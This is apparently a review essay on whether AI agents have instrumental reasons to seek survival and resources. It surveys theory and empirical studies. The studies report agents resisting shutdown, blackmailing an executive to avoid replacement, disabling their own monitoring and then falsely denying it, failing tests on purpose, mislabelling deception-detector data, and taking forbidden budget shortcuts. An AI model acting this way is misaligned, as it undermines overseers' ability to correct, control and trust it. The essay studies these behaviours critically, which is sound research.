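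Benson-Tilsen and Soares build open-ended goals into their model. In their "Bit Universe", as Thorstad describes it, an agent that wants as many usable bits as possible can burn bits in one region and use the energy to restore spent bits in another. If a bit is worth 1 in the region where people live and 3 elsewhere, burning a bit where people live to restore one elsewhere gains the agent 2 at every later step. We can compare this gain directly with an aversion to harming people, but we can't learn from the model how many agents would have such values.

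### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems about "most" goals describe optimal policies, but an agent trained with a given reward may learn to pursue something else. Turner and colleagues warn that trained agents are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks often can observe only part of their situation. In 2023, Turner added a stronger criticism to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online presentation of the theory. He wrote that the theory's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

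The theorems could still apply if we read the reward function as a description of what the agent has come to want. But we would then need to know which goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by counting reshuffles.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider a range of ways to make decisions, including choosing at random and learning from experience. Their results depend on whether a method is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. The reward function used in training could be such a setting. If a method is retargetable and more outcomes require power than don't, most settings will direct it towards power.

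Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that extending this to advanced AI is speculative. They suggest that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, they expect large-scale training to produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they prove. Turner and Tadepalli are also still counting, this time reward settings instead of goals. Developers don't choose settings at random, and a setting that makes an agent slightly prefer power counts as much as one that makes it want nothing else.

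Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address training more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards, and show that, under some simplifying assumptions, it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their assumption partly answers the objection that reshuffled values have nothing to do with real agents, because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. But many goals can fit the same training rewards and differ about situations that never came up, so the result still depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. To predict whether a trained agent would defy an instruction to shut down, a developer would also need to know how much the agent would give up to stay on.

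## How much survival and resources weigh with current AI agents

To measure how strong an AI agent's reason to stay on is, we can keep its task the same, increase what it must give up to avoid shutdown in small steps, and record the point at which it stops avoiding shutdown. The same test works for resources if we increase what the agent must give up to gain them.

### Finding the switching point

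Suppose an agent has sorted 900 of 1,000 documents when people tell it to shut down. It can stay on and sort the last 100, but doing so would spoil some of those it has already sorted. If it cares only about how many documents end up sorted, it should stay on as long as it would spoil fewer than 100. If it stays on when it would spoil fewer than 30 but shuts down at 30, it gives up a net gain of 70 sorted documents, so obeying is worth about 70 documents to it.

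We could separate survival from the task by having another system sort the last 100 documents. An agent that cares only about the documents would then gain nothing by continuing to run. If it would still spoil up to ten of them to keep running, either its reason to keep running outweighs its reason to obey by the value of about ten documents, or it doubts that the other system will do the work.

Language models choose partly at random, so an agent would probably switch gradually from avoiding shutdown to complying as avoiding it required a larger sacrifice. We could use the size of sacrifice at which it complies half the time as our measure. We can't work this out from how often the agent misbehaves in a single scenario. Two agents might each avoid shutdown in 90 per cent of runs when doing so requires no sacrifice, but one might comply as soon as it had to spoil a single document, while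 the other kept avoiding shutdown until it had to spoil 90.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) comes close to this test. A model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, graded from 0 to 10. Researchers can raise the grade to look for the length of shutdown at which the model switches to 2. Switching would mean giving up one point to avoid shutdown. Another version replaces shutdown with human oversight. Neither version would show whether the model would give up two points, or how much it values a point. The model also answers with a single digit, in what the prompt describes as a game.

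Larger studies give agents tools and more realistic work, but they usually compare only a few conditions. They can show whether a change in the agent's situation affected its choice, but we have to infer from that how much weight its reasons had.

### When the decision is about the agent itself

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 142 simulated decisions about themselves. In one, an agent at a hospital pharmacy finds a fault in its own dose checks and will be deactivated if it reports the fault. A simulated person leaves the decision to the agent. The researchers count it as self-preservation if the agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever its reason.

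Agents did this in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those the person never got the outcome they needed. The rate varied from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers acknowledge can be reasonable.

In 12 of the scenarios, the researchers also changed what the agent stood to lose. Self-preservation blocked the needed outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, and in 12 per cent when it faced only a restricted mode that kept its data.

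The agents' stated reasons changed too. The share of episodes in which they cited their own fate fell from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without them, the agents cited the task in roughly half as many episodes, and their own fate in as many as before. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but here they match the changes in behaviour.

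Zhang and colleagues also wrote pairs of scenarios in which the agent makes the same decision but somebody or something else bears the cost.

| What the agent did | How often in one version | How often in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data for training a detector of deception | 21% when the detector would monitor the agent | 7% when it would monitor another agent or an employee |
| Failed a knowledge test on purpose | 24% when a high score would get the agent replaced and deleted | 5% when the score had no such consequence |
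| Resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% when it did not |
| Resisted a cost cut | 51% when the cut would remove the agent | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

The first two rows are good evidence that some agents give some weight to their own fate. In the third, most of the resistance comes from concern for the clinic's notes, and in the fourth, agents resisted at least as much when they had nothing to lose. Someone who saw only the 54 per cent or 51 per cent figure might conclude that agents care a great deal about survival.

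These findings mostly support the view that the strength of an agent's reasons to seek power depends on its circumstances, since agents resisted less when they had less to lose. But models differed greatly. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome 39 percentage points less often when it faced restriction instead of deletion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour barely changed when the researchers lowered any of the eight pressures they tested. Gemini's reasons may be strong enough that none of these changes makes much difference, or it may not be weighing reasons at all.

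Agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of episodes, when the decision was to give up access or computing power. Accepting shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision for how often agents resisted. This suggests that resources may weigh at least as much with agents as survival does, but the ranking is uncertain because some types had only two scenarios.

### A threat that matters even to an adviser

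An agent may behave worse under threat without caring about its own survival. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose memes to post in a simulated market where popular posts earn more. Some memes were harmful because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. In one condition, the model had to reach a financial target or be eliminated from the market.

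The threat of elimination raised the average share of harmful choices from 43 to 58 per cent, and the share rose for every model. The models made these choices from the first round, so they weren't reacting to losses. They seem to have acted less ethically in order to survive.

The researchers then asked three models to advise a client instead of investing for themselves. If the models had been making harmful choices to protect themselves, we would expect fewer when they advised a client, but the rate rose by 9.1 percentage points on average. The threat therefore seems to make the target more important to the model, whoever benefits from reaching it.

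The models did this even though they could usually recognise the harm. When they judged 92 of the memes outside the market, they called 88 per cent of them harmful. This is only weak evidence against Thorstad's hope that an agent's other values will outweigh its reasons to pursue a goal, because an agent might post a nasty meme to win a game and still refuse to do anything catastrophic.

### When breaking a rule is the only way to finish

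In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven much less dramatic office tasks. In one, a team's cloud budget is too small to keep its service running properly. The agent can ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other tasks tempt agents to use an account that isn't theirs or to keep a machine running past its scheduled end.

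Agents took the forbidden shortcut, or a permitted version of it, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those 86 runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. Agents took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open and the rules were clear, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official route.

The formula for weight predicts an increase. Agents completed the task about 99 per cent of the time when the official route was open, so the shortcut could add only about 0.01 to their chance of success. Blocking that route raised the possible gain to nearly 1.

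The same reasoning may explain why telling agents that the task was critical had no effect, and why adding a threat to their existence had almost none. Even if a task becomes ten times as important, an improvement of 0.01 is worth only 0.1 of the original task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they didn't test whether higher stakes matter when the official route is blocked. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, an agent that complied was certain to lose something, so changing the size of the loss could make a real difference.

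Agents refrained from the shortcut in 82 per cent of runs even when the official route was blocked. When its budget was 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. Some agents may have refrained only because they couldn't make the shortcut work, but following the rule seems to have mattered more to many of them than finishing the task. This supports Thorstad's view that an agent can find resources useful and still have better reasons not to take them.

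The exceptions were often easy to change. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. Reporting the problem doesn't complete the task, so an agent that switches to it can't have had a very strong reason to take the shortcut. The samples are tiny, though, and most of the remaining cases involved transferring credits.

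### Shutdown halfway through a maths test

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

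These rates don't show that the models had strong reasons to stay on. The researchers had told them to solve the problems, and the models lost nothing by resisting. Palisade's tests that gave them a reason to comply are more informative. An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when it was told to shut down even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

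Each instruction is clearer than the last about what people want and may also give the model a stronger reason to comply, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from each. If it comes from the stronger reasons, the test is a little like a search for a switching point. In that case, an ordinary request is enough to outweigh GPT-5's reason to continue, while outweighing Grok 4's takes a very firm one.

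Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. Palisade changed both the wording and the placement of the instruction, and the placement may account for the increase. Its researchers listed survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible causes of the resistance, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation".

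Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, tested whether ambiguity was the cause. In a similar experiment, the team counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Any other action counted as a failure, even if the model was only trying to save its answers. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs by this strict standard. A warning that it must allow shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. When the team added that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, Gemini did so in all 1,000 runs.

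It also complied every time the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked every time on o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In a final version, the team restored the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run.

The last version is the most useful here because it removes the task without adding a firmer instruction. If the models had aimed to keep running for its own sake, they would still have had a reason to resist, but any such reason was too weak to outweigh an ordinary request. So in this setting, the evidence favours Sharadin's view that the reason is absent or very weak, at least once the agent has nothing left to do. Future agents with open-ended goals might never run out of things to do.

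### A threat of replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues found much worse behaviour when they placed models in fictional companies and let them read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The experiment varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction and whether the model faced replacement. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the findings, reports that either the conflict or the threat of replacement could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Every model misbehaved in at least some scenarios, but the models acted ethically when the researchers removed both conditions.

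The version with a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals comes closest to isolating survival as a motive. Anthropic told the models that the new system would share their goals. An agent that cares only about its goals has little reason to prevent such a replacement, just as Marian has little reason to protect her wish for a blue wall if a neighbour will paint it blue anyway. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some said that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted that the new system shared their goals, which would give them an ordinary instrumental reason to stay.

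Anthropic left the models without a good ethical option. Many chose blackmail over being replaced, but we don't know what they would have done if they could have appealed to someone else in the company. Anthropic also didn't test how large the drawbacks of blackmail had to be before the models stopped choosing it. The results refute the idea that an agent's reasons to survive are always too weak to matter. They fit the view that these reasons become strong in some circumstances, particularly when the agent has poor alternatives.

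### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Tests can be artificial, so even a few incidents from ordinary work are valuable. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both.

In the first incident, an agent had been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said that this might be an example of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to complete its task, but that it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". According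 to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not consider the incidents among its most severe.

Neither agent seems to have had much to gain from weakening the monitoring. At most, it helped the agent follow a routine instruction more literally. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed them not to. If they were weighing reasons, their reason to preserve the monitoring must have been even weaker. This is a small example of the danger on the strong view, which is that a slight reason can decide what an agent does because the agent has so little reason to do otherwise.

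The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, since the agent had already removed the monitor. It might have been trying to hide the removal or presenting its work as better than it was. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw similar claims in their tests, including one agent that said the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer. The researchers don't think such claims prove deliberate deception.

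### Why do agents behave this way?

These results have at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once. An agent might be reasoning about means and ends, misunderstanding its instructions, imitating stories about AI, playing along with what it takes to be a test, or persisting because its training rewarded persistence.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of instrumental reasoning. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of their conditions, but it helped with the task in only one. Agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed by reading the agents' actions and messages, the agent had tried the official route first. We would expect this behavior from an agent that wanted to finish the task and preferred not to break the rules.

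Some behaviour depends heavily on how much a prompt emphasises the goal. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing without such emphasis. The team added that real businesses hardly ever write prompts with that emphasis. This also fits instrumental reasoning, because an agent should have less reason to stay on when its goal matters less to it.

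Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance in the maths experiment, but the models may still have been reasoning instrumentally. If the instructions leave unclear whether people would rather have the answers or the shutdown, a model that stays on to produce the answers is still treating survival as a means to finish the task. Clearer instructions specify that obeying matters more. The DeepMind results are therefore good evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but weaker evidence against a convergent instrumental reason to survive. Ambiguity explains less of the agents' behaviour in the office experiment, where they had opened the relevant policy before taking the shortcut in 69 of the 83 confirmed cases.

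Imitation is a serious rival explanation in the blackmail scenario, which resembles a thriller. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude 4's safety training contained too few examples of agents using tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training one model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories that featured admirable AIs but weren't written to be about blackmail, cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

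Such training may also have given the model values that outweigh its reason to blackmail anyone, so it doesn't prove that imitation was the cause. But training on text can produce self-preserving behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. When it acted as a university help desk during a change of systems, it continued to recommend that the university keep it available, even though the user had repeatedly asked for a short note and not a pitch.

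Imitation could also explain why models protect each other, even though doing so does little for their own goals. Researchers at the University of California found that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of another model it had worked well with, though the prompt didn't emphasise a goal. They told Fortune (2026) that models might be copying a human instinct to protect others.

Believing that it is being tested can make an agent behave better or worse. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests that tests may understate the danger. But Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to think the situation was real might also have made blackmail more likely. In the maths experiment, by contrast,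 Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes mistook the shutdown warning for part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by telling agents they were being evaluated, which reduced self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read called nearly every episode a test and still showed the behaviour. Recognising a test is therefore unlikely to explain most of their results.

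Training models to persist is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model, trained to work for long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model until the company had built new tests and safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model misbehaved because it had been trained not to give up, so it kept trying even when it reached the limits of the closed environment where it was working.

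A persistent agent may have learned to keep going, much as a person can work late out of habit, without calculating that removing an obstacle will help. A switching-point test would show the difference by raising the penalty for continuing until it exceeded anything the agent could gain. An agent that was weighing means and ends would then stop, whereas one acting from habit might not.

### More capable agents

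Resistance doesn't simply increase as models improve, and training seems to matter at least as much as capability. Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation far less often than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. In Palisade's experiment, though, the three most capable models resisted most.

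Training a model on scenarios like those in a particular test may not improve its behaviour elsewhere, however. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the test, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for refusing cut it to about 3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did. A low rate in a familiar scenario is therefore weak evidence of how heavily survival would weigh in a new one.

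As in the server example, greater capability can reduce both the benefit of a shortcut and the drawbacks of taking it. More capable agents will also work on longer tasks, and OpenAI warns that persistence gives an agent more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

None of these experiments offered an agent lasting power over people, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that nothing in Palisade's maths test could have caused significant harm. An agent might break a budget rule but still refuse to harm anyone, or obey every budget rule but act differently if it could gain enough. Even the cleanest results don't rule out rare exceptions. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but an agent that took them 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of taking none in that many runs.
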